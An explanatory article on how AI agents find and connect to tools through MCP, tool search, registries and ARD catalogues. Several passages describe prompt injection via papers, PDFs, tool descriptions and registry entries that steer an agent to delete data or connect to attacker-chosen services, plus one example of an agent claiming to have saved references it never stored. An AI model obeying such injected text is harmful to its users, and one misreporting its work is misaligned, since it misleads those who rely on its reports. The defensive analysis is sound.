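# AI agents that find and connect to their own tools: how it works and how it goes wrong

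## How an agent calls a tool, and what changes when it looks for tools itself

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop where it can call tools and read their results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "search for papers" or "add a reference to the library". A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs tools to act on a file, an account or a web service. For most of agents' short history, a person chose those tools beforehand. An agent can now also search for tools it wasn't given and connect to them during a task. This saves the user much of the setup, but it also means that software makes decisions a person used to make about which tools to trust.

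*ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) prompted a language model to alternate between written reasoning and Wikipedia lookups. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023) trained a model to write calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into its own text.

Suppose a user asks an AI research assistant to write a literature review, store the references in a citation manager and export the review as a formatted document. The assistant can search for papers and read them, but it starts without a citation manager or an export tool. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) says that a model without tools suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands". Typing sixty references into a citation manager is tedious, so most users would rather the assistant found both tools itself. Whether they should let it depends on what happens inside a tool call.

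### One tool call, step by step

Suppose someone has already connected the citation manager to the host, the application that runs the model, holds its connections and carries out its tool calls. The host might be a chat app, a coding program or a company's own script.

Before the model starts on the request, the host places tool definitions in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input when it generates its next words. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The context does not include the tool's code, and the model has no independent way to check that the description is true.

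The model reads the definitions together with the user's request. If a call looks useful, it writes one as a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each input. The model only writes this text; the host reads it, may check it against the input format or ask the user for approval, and then sends the request to the service with any credentials the connection needs. The service does the work and returns a result, which the host adds to the context as text. Then the model runs again on the longer context and writes either another call or its answer to the user.

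Errors come back by the same route. If the assistant sends a malformed date, the service can return an error message in words, and the model can correct the date and try again. This kind of feedback helps explain why agents first caught on in programming. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* reports from a talk by David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, that coding agents began to spread in 2025, when feedback from compilers and automated tests could keep a model on track even though it was still unreliable on long tasks.

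One request often sets off many calls. A request involving sixty references may mean sixty calls to the citation manager, and a user who has to approve each one by hand will probably stop reading them by the tenth. But because the model only writes the calls and the host carries them out, a builder can set limits in the host. A call to a tool the host does not have does nothing, and the host can refuse any call before it leaves the machine.

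### The two messages that matter in MCP

Early hosts used custom code for every service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces that code with an open standard that hosts use to list and call outside services' tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it has been a project of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since December 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a host through MCP. It can run on the user's computer or on the internet, and products often call the link to it a connector.

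With the first message, `tools/list`, the host asks a server which tools it offers. A citation manager might return a list with this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "add_reference",
  "description": "Add a reference to the user's library",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "doi": { "type": "string", "description": "DOI of the paper" }
    },
    "required": ["doi"]
  }
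}
```

That is the tool definition, and the host can pass it to the model almost unchanged. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that defines both messages, lets a server change its list over time and vary it according to the permissions that come with the request. The list for an account with read-only access may omit `add_reference`. Each list includes a time limit, `ttlMs`, for how long the host may reuse its copy.

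When the model decides to store a paper, the host sends the second message, `tools/call`. In the version of the protocol dated 2026-07-28 it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_reference",
    "arguments": { "doi": "10.1000/example" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
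        "name": "research-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server's reply contains the result, usually as text such as "Reference added", and a flag showing whether the call failed. A server can also reply that it needs something first, such as confirmation that the user wants to delete three files. The host collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

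The July version changed the `_meta` block. According to Model Context Protocol's presentation of the release candidate, connections in the previous version began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number that every later request had to repeat. Now each request carries its own protocol version and sender details, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that has to keep data between calls returns an identifier instead. Our research assistant might create a collection called "Literature review", receive an identifier for it, and include that identifier in each of the sixty calls that follow. The model can see the identifier and reuse it across tools, which the protocol's maintainers consider an advantage over session data hidden in the connection.

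The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that a model can "discover and invoke" them automatically. The word "discover" can mislead newcomers, because the host must already have the server's address. A `tools/list` request to the citation manager returns that manager's tools, but it doesn't help an assistant that has no citation manager yet. Finding a server and getting permission to use it are both separate steps from listing its tools.

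### How widely people use MCP

The broadest measure is the number of downloads of the software kits for building MCP hosts and servers. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and a single busy company can account for a great many downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many people use the kits.

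Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. Claude, Anthropic's model, was handling over 1.2 billion of them a month through MCP connectors in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITmedia. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives only a ratio for ChatGPT, whose users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January. A low January level could explain a ratio that large, but calls also more than doubled during August alone, which is harder to explain that way.

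The number of servers has also grown. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 16,548 unique servers in the public MCP registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day. A separate census, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), found 21,643 in August. The two papers' counts are consistent if the second census ran around 9 August.

However, many listed servers seem to be abandoned. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried to reach 179 internet addresses from two public directories, deliberately mixing popular and obscure servers. Only 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds. Anthropic's own directory of connectors for Claude was much shorter, with over 950 servers in July 2026, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). By November the company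 claimed more than 10,000 connectors for Claude, but Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* pointed out that nobody had independently verified that figure.

These counts show that MCP is the common way to connect agents to tools, but they don't separate calls to tools that a person connected from calls to tools that an agent found itself. The share of traffic from agents that choose their own connections is unknown.

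### Who decides what the agent can reach

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for controlling connections, enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions. Under this design, the host also keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the part it needs. Whoever builds the host decides how much of this work to leave to the model. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

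The oldest arrangement is a fixed set of tools. A developer, a user or an administrator connects the services before the task begins, and the host loads all their definitions at the start. That person decides what the agent can reach, and the model only chooses which of those tools to call. Our research assistant has no citation manager in its set, so it has to stop and tell the user.

A developer with hundreds of tools may prefer to keep them in a tool library, the set already supplied to the host, and let the model look up definitions as it needs them. This is called tool search. The model now chooses which definitions to read, so it can miss a suitable tool or pick a poor one, but it can still find only the tools that the developer put in the library. If the library has no citation manager, for example, the search for one fails and the assistant tells the user.

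That boundary disappears when the search runs over an outside registry, a searchable index of tools or servers from one or many publishers. What the assistant can find then depends on who chose to publish and on what the registry's operator lists and ranks highly. The model picks from the results. A person may still have to approve the connection, which is an important safeguard, but they have little information to go on. *Same Name, Different Server* found no tool definitions in 72,606 version records from the public MCP registry, because the registry's format has no place for them. A user who approves a citation manager based on its registry entry has read the publisher's summary but has not seen any of the tools.

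In the last arrangement, the agent connects to a tool and obtains access without a person setting it up. For example, the assistant picks a citation manager, and the host opens the connection, gets an access token (a credential that lets its holder act on an account within stated limits) and starts sending references. No person reviews the service before it receives the data. Whether the agent uses the service depends on rules that a developer or administrator wrote earlier or, if there are none, on the model's choice.

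Anthropic offers companies a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, so that employees find it already connected when they first log in. This can look like the previous arrangement because the employee clicks nothing, but a named person chose the service and can answer for it. Who chose the service and when is the important difference between products, and the number of confirmation boxes doesn't show it.

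MCP also leaves the builder to decide whether to ask a person before a tool call runs. Under the specification, there "should" always be a human able to refuse a tool call, but in a technical standard "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The same page lets hosts choose how to involve the user, so a host that never asks anyone for approval can still comply with MCP.

### Why text that an agent reads can redirect it

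All four arrangements are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. This weakness matters more as the person is less involved. The attacker doesn't need access to the host or the user's account, and only has to write something the agent will later read, such as a web page or a paper.

This happens because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and the results of earlier calls in one context, as the same kind of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that nothing typed into a name field could run as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers label the parts of the context and train models to give a user's request more weight than a sentence inside a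 document. These measures help, but no mechanism guarantees that a model will treat a passage only as information and not follow instructions in it.

It is useful for a builder to distinguish text by where it came from. Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote or vouched for. For the research assistant, that includes every paper it opens. Even an assistant with a fixed set of tools is exposed, because an attacker could put instructions in a PDF to make it delete references from a citation manager that the user connected in good faith.

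An agent that looks for its own tools reads more text written by strangers, and does so while deciding whom to trust. Registry entries are written to attract users, and tool definitions come from whoever runs the server. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model takes in a tool's description as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer what the model does. The amount of such text is growing. In *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), Anthropic introduced a way for servers to supply "skills", written guidance on using their tools for longer pieces of work. Diario TI noted that the announcement gives no detail on how anyone reviews those instructions.

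When an agent has a fixed set of tools, an injected sentence can at worst make it misuse services that somebody chose. Once the agent can add connections, the sentence can also influence which services it connects to. A paper on the assistant's reading list might include a line addressed to AI systems that recommends a particular export service, and the model may treat the recommendation as part of its task. The host, not the model, opens the connection, so the host can still refuse, but only if someone has given it a rule for when to do so.

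## Searching a tool library that the developer has supplied

Loading every tool definition at the start works well for ten tools but badly for several hundred, because the definitions take up context. Models read context in tokens, and providers bill for it in the same unit. These tokens are short pieces of text, unrelated to access tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a host connected to five workplace services: GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk. Their 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. GitHub accounts for 26,000 of these, and the project tracker Jira would add another 17,000.

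The model needs the definitions every time it runs, so an assistant that makes sixty calls reads them sixty times. Providers charge less for text that a model has processed recently. Microsoft's *Tool search*, an article on the search feature in its Foundry platform, puts the discount at roughly 90%. But the discount doesn't free any context, and the unused definitions still draw the model's attention away from the user's request.

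A longer list also makes it harder for the model to choose the right tool. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, gave a Qwen model all the definitions at once and had it pick a tool for each request in ToolBench, a public benchmark. It picked correctly 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% from 640. In another test, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew. The definitions of 752 of Alibaba Cloud's own tools did not fit in the model's context.

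### Anthropic's tool search, step by step

Suppose the developer of our research assistant has supplied 400 tools, and `add_reference` is one of them. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the host still sends all 400 definitions with every request to the API, the interface through which a program uses the model. It marks most of them as deferred:

```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "tool_search_tool_bm25_20251119",
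      "name": "tool_search_tool_bm25"
    },
    {
      "name": "add_reference",
      "description": "Add a reference to the user's library",
      "input_schema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "doi": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["doi"]
      },
      "defer_loading": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The API keeps the deferred definitions out of the context. Claude starts with the search tool and the tools the developer has not marked as deferred, which Anthropic suggests should be the three to five the agent uses most.

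When Claude needs something it doesn't have, it writes a search call, for example "add a reference to a library". The API compares this query with each tool's name and description and with the names and descriptions of its inputs. It returns references to the matching tools, up to five unless Claude asks for more:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_search_tool_search_result",
  "tool_references": [
    { "type": "tool_reference", "tool_name": "add_reference" }
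  ]
}
```

The API then expands each reference into the full definition at that point in the conversation. Claude reads the definition and writes an ordinary call to `add_reference`, which the host carries out. Because the definition is added at the end of the context, the text before it stays the same and the provider can still apply its discount.

The tool remains available in later turns. However, Anthropic notes that its Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents, drops a found tool when it compacts the messages in which the agent found it. The agent then has to search again, which could happen halfway through the sixty references. Every search also adds a round trip, so loading everything is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten tools.

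OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar feature in which the developer groups tools into "namespaces". At the start, the model reads only each group's name and description, and it opens a group when it needs one. This gives the model some idea of what it can search for. The developer can get the same effect with Anthropic's API by listing the tool categories in the instructions.

Many coding agents now work this way. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven of them, found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex defer tool definitions. A third agent, Hermes, uses search only when definitions from MCP servers and plugins would fill more than 10% of the context. GitHub has also turned on tool search by default in its Copilot command-line agent, for models that support it.

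### What the companies measured, and what others found

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, search cut the context used before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on evaluations with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These results come from internal tests, and Anthropic doesn't name the tasks or say how many there were. The models are also old, with Opus 4.5 marked as deprecated in Anthropic's current documentation and Opus 4 not listed among the models that support the feature. Opus 4.5 gained much less than Opus 4, probably because it already coped better with a long list, so a builder shouldn't expect a 25-point gain from a current model.

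A later result from OpenAI fits that reading. *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that the company ran GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark built on real MCP servers, with all 36 servers connected. Tool search cut token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged.

Arcade.dev, which sells a competing product, got a much worse result from Anthropic's search while the search was still in beta. The company loaded 4,027 tools and gave Claude 25 everyday requests, such as posting a message in Slack. The search returned the right tool for 14 requests (56%) with pattern matching and 16 (64%) with keyword ranking. With so few requests, the true rate for keyword ranking could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Stacklok, another vendor, reported 48% for Anthropic's search and 98% for its own. Both companies benefit if Anthropic scores poorly,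 but Arcade.dev published its code, and the misses it lists are easy to understand.

Microsoft reports that on ToolRet, a benchmark with more than 44,000 tools, the right tool was among Foundry's first ten results for only 40% to 46% of the targets, depending on the category. Many tool descriptions were too vague or described the implementation instead of what a user would ask for. Microsoft then added search terms used only for indexing, so that a tool called `execute_query` also turns up for "dashboard" or "sales report". End-to-end accuracy improved by about 55% and came within about 4% of what the model achieved with the whole catalogue loaded. If both percentages are relative, the untuned search had reached only about 62% of that level. A developer who turned on search here and did nothing else would have saved a lot of tokens but lost a large part of the agent's accuracy.

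### Patterns, keywords and meaning

In the simplest search, Claude writes a regular expression, which is a text pattern that can include wildcards, and the API returns the tools whose text matches it. This works well when tools have consistent names, so a search for `github_` finds all the GitHub tools. But it can miss relevant tools that use different wording. A search for "cite" doesn't match "citation", and neither word appears in the definition of `add_reference`.

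BM25 is a ranking formula from document search. A tool scores points for each word it shares with the query, and a word that few tools contain earns more points than a common one. Each repeat of a word adds fewer points, and the formula adjusts for length so that long descriptions don't rank higher just because they contain more words. A tool can match even if the query contains extra words, but some of the words must still match.

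Embedding search can find a relevant tool even when its definition shares no words with the query. A separate model turns each definition into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Citation" and "reference", for example, have similar embeddings. The same model converts the query, and the search returns the tools with the closest embeddings. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, searched 370 functions from a public benchmark. BM25 ranked the correct function first for 60.0% of requests, compared with 73.2% for embedding search.

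Embeddings are weaker on product names and identifiers, where exact spelling matters more than meaning. So Li and colleagues ran both an embedding search and a BM25 keyword search, then merged the rankings by scoring each tool based on the sum of its reciprocal ranks. On 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, the right tool was in the first 15 results 98.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for embeddings alone and 67.7% for BM25 alone. The test favours the combination, since cloud services are full of identifiers and the team was measuring its own gateway. On ToolBench, where descriptions are more generic, the combination beat embeddings by only 97.5% to 95.5% with 640 tools.

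### MCP-Zero and the structured request

Search results also depend on who writes the query. Users rarely write in the language of tool documentation. "Debug the file", for example, calls for separate tools to read files, analyse code and run commands, but mentions none of them. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) therefore has the model write the request itself when it identifies a missing tool. The request has one field for the platform the model needs and another for the operation and its target, so our assistant might write "reference manager" and "add a paper by its DOI".

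The search then runs in two stages. First it compares the platform field with a description of each server and with a longer summary that another language model wrote beforehand, keeps the better of the two matches, and picks out the most promising servers. Within those servers, it compares the operation field with the description of each tool. Both comparisons give a cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The final ranking combines them:

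```text
score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)
```

Suppose one tool has match scores of 0.8 for the server and 0.5 for the operation, and another has 0.65 for both. The first gets an overall score of 0.32 and the second about 0.27. Although the two pairs have the same sum, the formula favors one strong match over two middling ones. If the model finds the returned tools unsuitable, it can rewrite the request and search again.

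Fei and colleagues collected 396 servers from the official MCP repository in April 2025 and kept the 308 with complete documentation. These servers offered 2,797 tools, whose definitions would fill 248,100 tokens. They hid a target tool among up to 2,797 others and asked three models to find it. MCP-Zero clearly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1 did just as well with every definition loaded.

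They also ran a test with 48 tools taken from API-Bank, an older collection of conversations. The table shows how often each model found the right tool in single-turn conversations with all 48 tools available.

| Model | All definitions loaded | MCP-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 96.6% |

Average token use fell from 6,308 to 111. Searching with the user's own words reached only 71.6%, so most of the method's advantage over ordinary retrieval came from letting the model write the query. Because API-Bank doesn't group its tools by server, the researchers skipped the first stage, so these figures don't test the two-stage routing. With a small hand-picked set of tools and longer conversations, search lowered Claude's score from 100% with everything loaded to 91.4% with MCP-Zero.

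Another group found lower numbers. *Indexing the Unreadable* (2026), which proposes a different search method, tested MCP-Zero on English queries from two data sets. A correct service appeared in MCP-Zero's first ten results for 68.8% of the queries from one data set and 52.0% from the other.

### The chance of a correct call

For a call to be correct, the search has to return the right tool, the model has to choose it from the results, and the model has to fill in the inputs correctly. The chance of all three is a product:

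```text
P(correct call) = P(found) × P(chosen, if found) × P(inputs right, if chosen)
```

If, for illustration, an agent finds the right tool 90% of the time and gets each of the other two steps right 95% of the time, the whole call succeeds about 81% of the time. Roughly one call in five goes wrong, even though no step fails more than 10% of the time. A task that needs two different tools, such as storing references and then exporting the review, succeeds about 66% of the time if the errors are independent.

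The same formula shows when search helps. With every definition loaded, the chance of finding the tool is 1, but the agent may choose correctly from the crowded list only 80% of the time. Multiplying by 0.95 for the inputs gives 0.76, slightly below the 0.81 with search. On these assumptions, search improves the overall success rate if it finds the right tool more than 84% of the time (0.80 divided by 0.95). Li and colleagues' combined search would easily exceed that threshold, but the search that Arcade.dev tested would not.

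The last factor matters most for repetitive work. Sixty calls to `add_reference` may need only one search, but they need sixty correct inputs. If each input has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of getting all sixty right at the first attempt is below 5%. The service will reject some of the bad inputs, and the model can fix those, but the service won't reject a valid DOI that belongs to the wrong paper.

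Better search results don't always improve the final choice of tool by as much. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026), embeddings raised the share of right tools that appeared in the first 15 results from 54.9% to 62.5%, but the final choice was correct less than one percentage point more often. The extra tools were presumably also hard to recognise at the next stage. Returning more results can also make the final choice less accurate. Repantis and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the length of the shortlist varied with the request, and 87.1% when it always got five tools.

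In tests on whole tasks, finding the right tool often seems to be the smaller problem. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had agents search 511 tools by keyword. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools they needed and called 81% to 83% of them, but passed only 34% to 49% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at finding tools, but Opus's pass rate was about 15 percentage points higher. Finding tools can be the harder part for other models. In *LiveMACE* (2026), 97.8% of Qwen3-Max's calls were valid, but it scored only 0.736 for finding suitable tools. A builder who records only the final pass rate can't tell whether an agent struggles to find tools or to complete tasks with them.

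### What failure looks like

When the search misses a tool, the failure is easy to overlook. If nothing matches, Anthropic's API returns an empty list, not an error, and the model may conclude that the tool doesn't exist. In Arcade.dev's test, the search failed to return `Gmail_SendEmail` for a request to send an email. Developers can reduce this problem by writing tool descriptions in the words users use and by keeping essential tools loaded. Microsoft also advises telling the agent to search before it decides that something is impossible.

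Near-duplicate tools cause a different error, in which the agent calls the wrong tool and the call still succeeds. Anthropic gives `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel` as an example of a pair that models confuse. If our research assistant's library holds one tool for adding references to a personal collection and another for adding them to the whole laboratory's, the assistant can put sixty references in the wrong collection and get "Reference added" each time. But returning a near-duplicate is not always a mistake. Arcade.dev counted it as a miss when the search returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of `Youtube_SearchVideos`, though the two may well do the same job. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) argues that benchmarks with only one accepted answer make searches look worse than they are, and introduces a benchmark that accepts several.

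The model may also produce an answer without using the tool. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests agents on accounting work, lists this as a type of failure, separate from cases where the agent identifies the right tool but never calls it. The research assistant might write a bibliography from memory and say it has saved the references. The text can look perfect, but the host's log will contain no call to the citation manager. Comparing the agent's claims with that log catches this failure without anyone having to judge the text.

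### What a supplied library protects against

Anthropic's API rejects a request if a search returns a reference to a tool that isn't in the developer's list. A sentence hidden in a PDF can make Claude search for an unknown export service, but it can't add that service to the library. Li and colleagues apply each user's permissions to the search itself, so a user who isn't allowed to delete anything never gets a deletion tool in the results.

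Without such permissions, deferring a tool only hides it. The same hidden sentence could lead Claude to search for `delete_reference` and call it, and the API would load the definition like any other. The builder has to check permissions when the host carries out the call. In Foundry, the model calls every tool it finds through a single tool named `call_tool`, so an approval rule has to check the tool name inside that call. Otherwise, it will treat reading a reference and deleting one as the same action.

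Searching a tool library doesn't check whether its tools are safe. A developer who connects GitHub's server accepts 35 tool definitions at once, perhaps without reading them. The operator of a malicious server in the library could word its tool definitions so that they rank above others in the search results.

In one version of OpenAI's tool search, called "client-executed," the developer's own code determines which tools the agent can find. The developer's program does the lookup and may return tools that weren't in the original request. OpenAI calls this an advanced workflow and tells developers to expose only tool definitions they trust. If the program queries a public registry, the agent loses the protection of a library supplied by the developer.

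## Finding services that nobody configured

When the research assistant finds no citation manager in its tool library, it has to look elsewhere for an MCP server that stores references. It needs the server's address and enough description to judge whether the server suits the task. A web search might turn up a citation manager's home page, but companies write home pages for people. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* points out that a program also needs to know which inputs the service accepts, what authority it requires and who operates it.

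### The MCP registry and server cards

The protocol's maintainers opened the official MCP registry in September 2025. To list a server, a publisher submits a short record with a name, a description, a version number and either a web address or the location of a package to install. The name starts with a GitHub account or a domain, and the registry checks that the publisher controls it. A record called `io.github.alice/citations` therefore comes from whoever controls the GitHub account `alice`. The registry doesn't host the server's code or check that it is safe.

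The registry also gives an agent little help in choosing a server. When the registry opened, its search only matched text in server names, so a query for "bibliography" would miss Alice's server. The maintainers expected other organisations to copy the records and build better search and curation. But since the records contain no tool definitions, anyone who builds a better search has to rely on the publisher's description or connect to thousands of servers and request each one's list of tools.

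A proposal for "server cards", small files that each describe an MCP server, would put more of this information on the server's own domain. A program could read the card before connecting. The proposal does not yet set a final address for the file, so a program that has the domain would still have to guess the address. An assistant that doesn't have the domain couldn't use the card at all.

### Agentic Resource Discovery

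Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is an open specification for finding services by describing a task. Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face and seven other companies announced it on 17 June 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* names the others as Cisco, Databricks, GoDaddy, NVIDIA, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake.

A publisher puts a catalogue file on its own domain. Registries crawl the web for these files and index them. An agent's host then sends a registry a request in plain language, gets back a ranked list of services, and connects to one of them. A catalogue can list MCP servers, ordinary web APIs, skills and other agents.

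The current version is 0.91, though published accounts disagree. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) dates it 26 August and still labels it a proposal. For earlier versions, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) dates version 0.5 to 28 May, while API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* gives the same date for version 0.9. Three weeks before that date, a nearly identical draft was titled *Agent Finder Specification* (2026).

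Accounts also differ on who governs ARD. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* places it under a Linux Foundation working group, but Google's announcement connects that group only with AI Catalog, the file format ARD builds on. AGNTCY (2026), a project that develops a directory for agents, makes the same distinction between the catalogue format and ARD's search layer above it. When the ARD draft was at version 0.9, API Evangelist, a research site about APIs, found no foundation or charter for ARD itself. A file in the code repository named ARD's three authors as responsible for approving changes. So the Linux Foundation hosts the work on the file format, while ARD's authors controlled ARD itself, at least until the summer.

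ARD had no tagged release when its identifier prefix changed from `urn:ai:` to `urn:air:`, and two companies were still publishing the old prefix at the end of July.

### The catalogue file

Suppose an invented company called CiteShelf runs a citation manager with an MCP server. Its catalogue could look like this:

```json
{
  "specVersion": "1.0",
  "host": { "displayName": "CiteShelf" },
  "entries": [
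    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:citeshelf.example:server:library",
      "displayName": "CiteShelf library",
      "type": "application/mcp-server-card+json",
      "url": "https://citeshelf.example/mcp/card.json",
      "description": "Stores references and formats bibliographies.",
      "representativeQueries": [
        "save these papers to my reference library",
        "make a bibliography from a list of DOIs"
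      ],
      "trustManifest": {
        "identity": "https://citeshelf.example",
        "identityType": "https"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Every entry needs an identifier, a display name, a type and either a `url` or a `data` field. The identifier contains the publisher's domain. The type specifies the kind of file, in this case a server card. Because `url` gives the card's full address, ARD works wherever the card is on the domain. With `data`, a publisher can put the whole description in the catalogue, including tool definitions, which a host could show to a user before connecting.

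The `representativeQueries` field lists two to five requests a user might make. Registries turn these into embeddings and compare them with incoming requests. The publisher of 0xinsider, a data service for prediction markets, spent more time on this field than on any other. In *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider*, he compares the work to writing search keywords, which a dishonest publisher can do with equal care.

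Version 0.5 puts the file at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`. For version 0.91, 0xinsider's publisher used `/.well-known/ard.json`, and so does *ard-publish*, a package that builds and checks catalogues. Registries may look in either place, so a publisher should probably serve the file at both.

A registry can look for the file at the standard address on any domain it knows. The publisher can also advertise the file in the HTML of a web page, in the domain's DNS records, or in `robots.txt`, where websites leave instructions for crawlers. In the 0xinsider case, the site's firewall challenged visitors that didn't look like browsers, so it blocked registries from the new file while still letting them read the old one. The publisher fixed this with one line in the firewall's rules.

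Getting into the index can take longer. On 23 September, the registry ora.ai did not return 0xinsider for a question the service could answer. A search for its name found it, but only through entries ora.ai had written itself. The registry had not yet read any of the nine entries in 0xinsider's own catalogue.

### One search, from request to connection

Our research assistant runs at a university that has its own ARD registry. The host sends this request to the registry's `/search` address:

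```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "store references from a list of DOIs in a citation manager",
    "filter": {
      "type": ["application/mcp-server-card+json"]
    }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 2
}
```

The registry answers:

```json
{
  "results": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:citeshelf.example:server:library",
      "displayName": "CiteShelf library",
      "type": "application/mcp-server-card+json",
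      "url": "https://citeshelf.example/mcp/card.json",
      "description": "Stores references and formats bibliographies.",
      "score": 93,
      "source": "https://registry.university.example/"
    },
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:labnotes.example:server:notebook",
      "displayName": "LabNotes",
      "type": "application/mcp-server-card+json",
      "url": "https://labnotes.example/mcp/card.json",
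      "description": "Shared notebook with a reading list.",
      "score": 64,
      "source": "https://registry.university.example/"
    }
  ],
  "referrals": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:toolfinder.example:registry:public",
      "displayName": "Public tool finder",
      "type": "application/ai-registry+json",
      "url": "https://toolfinder.example/search"
    }
  ]
}
```

These messages follow the format in version 0.5, with the newer prefix and type name. To match, an entry has to be relevant to the text and pass every filter. The registry's operator chooses how to measure relevance, for example by comparing embeddings or by having a language model extract the requirements first. The relevance score runs from 0 to 100.

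The remaining steps don't involve ARD. The host reads the server card, opens an MCP connection, obtains an access token if the service requires one, and then sends the usual `tools/list` and `tools/call` messages. Bu and colleagues leave authentication to the service's own protocol, so a search result doesn't give CiteShelf access to anything or give the assistant a CiteShelf account.

A registry may also offer its search as an MCP tool. A user can then add the registry to a host that doesn't support ARD, like any other MCP server, and the model can call the search when it lacks a tool. But the search only returns text to the model's context. If the host lets only users add connections, the assistant can recommend CiteShelf and give its address, but a user has to add the connection.

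### Referrals to other registries

The `federation` setting controls whether and how a search extends to other registries. With `none`, the registry searches only its own index. With `auto`, the default, it also queries other registries and merges their results with its own. With `referrals`, it returns the addresses of other registries, and the host decides whether to query them.

Suppose the university lists a citation manager but no export tool. With `referrals`, the host can take the citation manager from the university's list and follow the referral to a public registry for the export tool. The host detects that it is leaving the university's list, so a builder can make it stop at that point and ask the user.

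With `auto`, the first registry makes that decision. Each result has a `source` field showing which registry supplied it, so the host can still separate the university's results from outside ones. But by then the search text has gone to the other registries, and if the assistant's query named the subject of an unpublished study, their operators will have read it.

Registries had little to refer to in the summer. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) tested the four reference registries and found that every referral led to a second index run by the same operator. The public registry in the specification's examples, `finder.nlweb.ai`, did not resolve to an address.

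### What the trust data can prove

The entry's identifier names `citeshelf.example` as the source of CiteShelf's library, but anyone could type that domain into a file. According to ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a registry must verify that the catalogue is on the domain it names, or that cryptographic evidence binds it to that domain. The optional `trustManifest` can hold this evidence, and the identity in it must match the domain in the identifier. The same rule applies to the 0xinsider catalogue, which its publisher rebuilt for version 0.91.

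A successful check shows the host which domain the entry came from. This stops a stranger from publishing a tax service in Google's name, but the stranger can still register a domain that looks like CiteShelf's and pass the check. The check also doesn't show what the server does with the references it receives.

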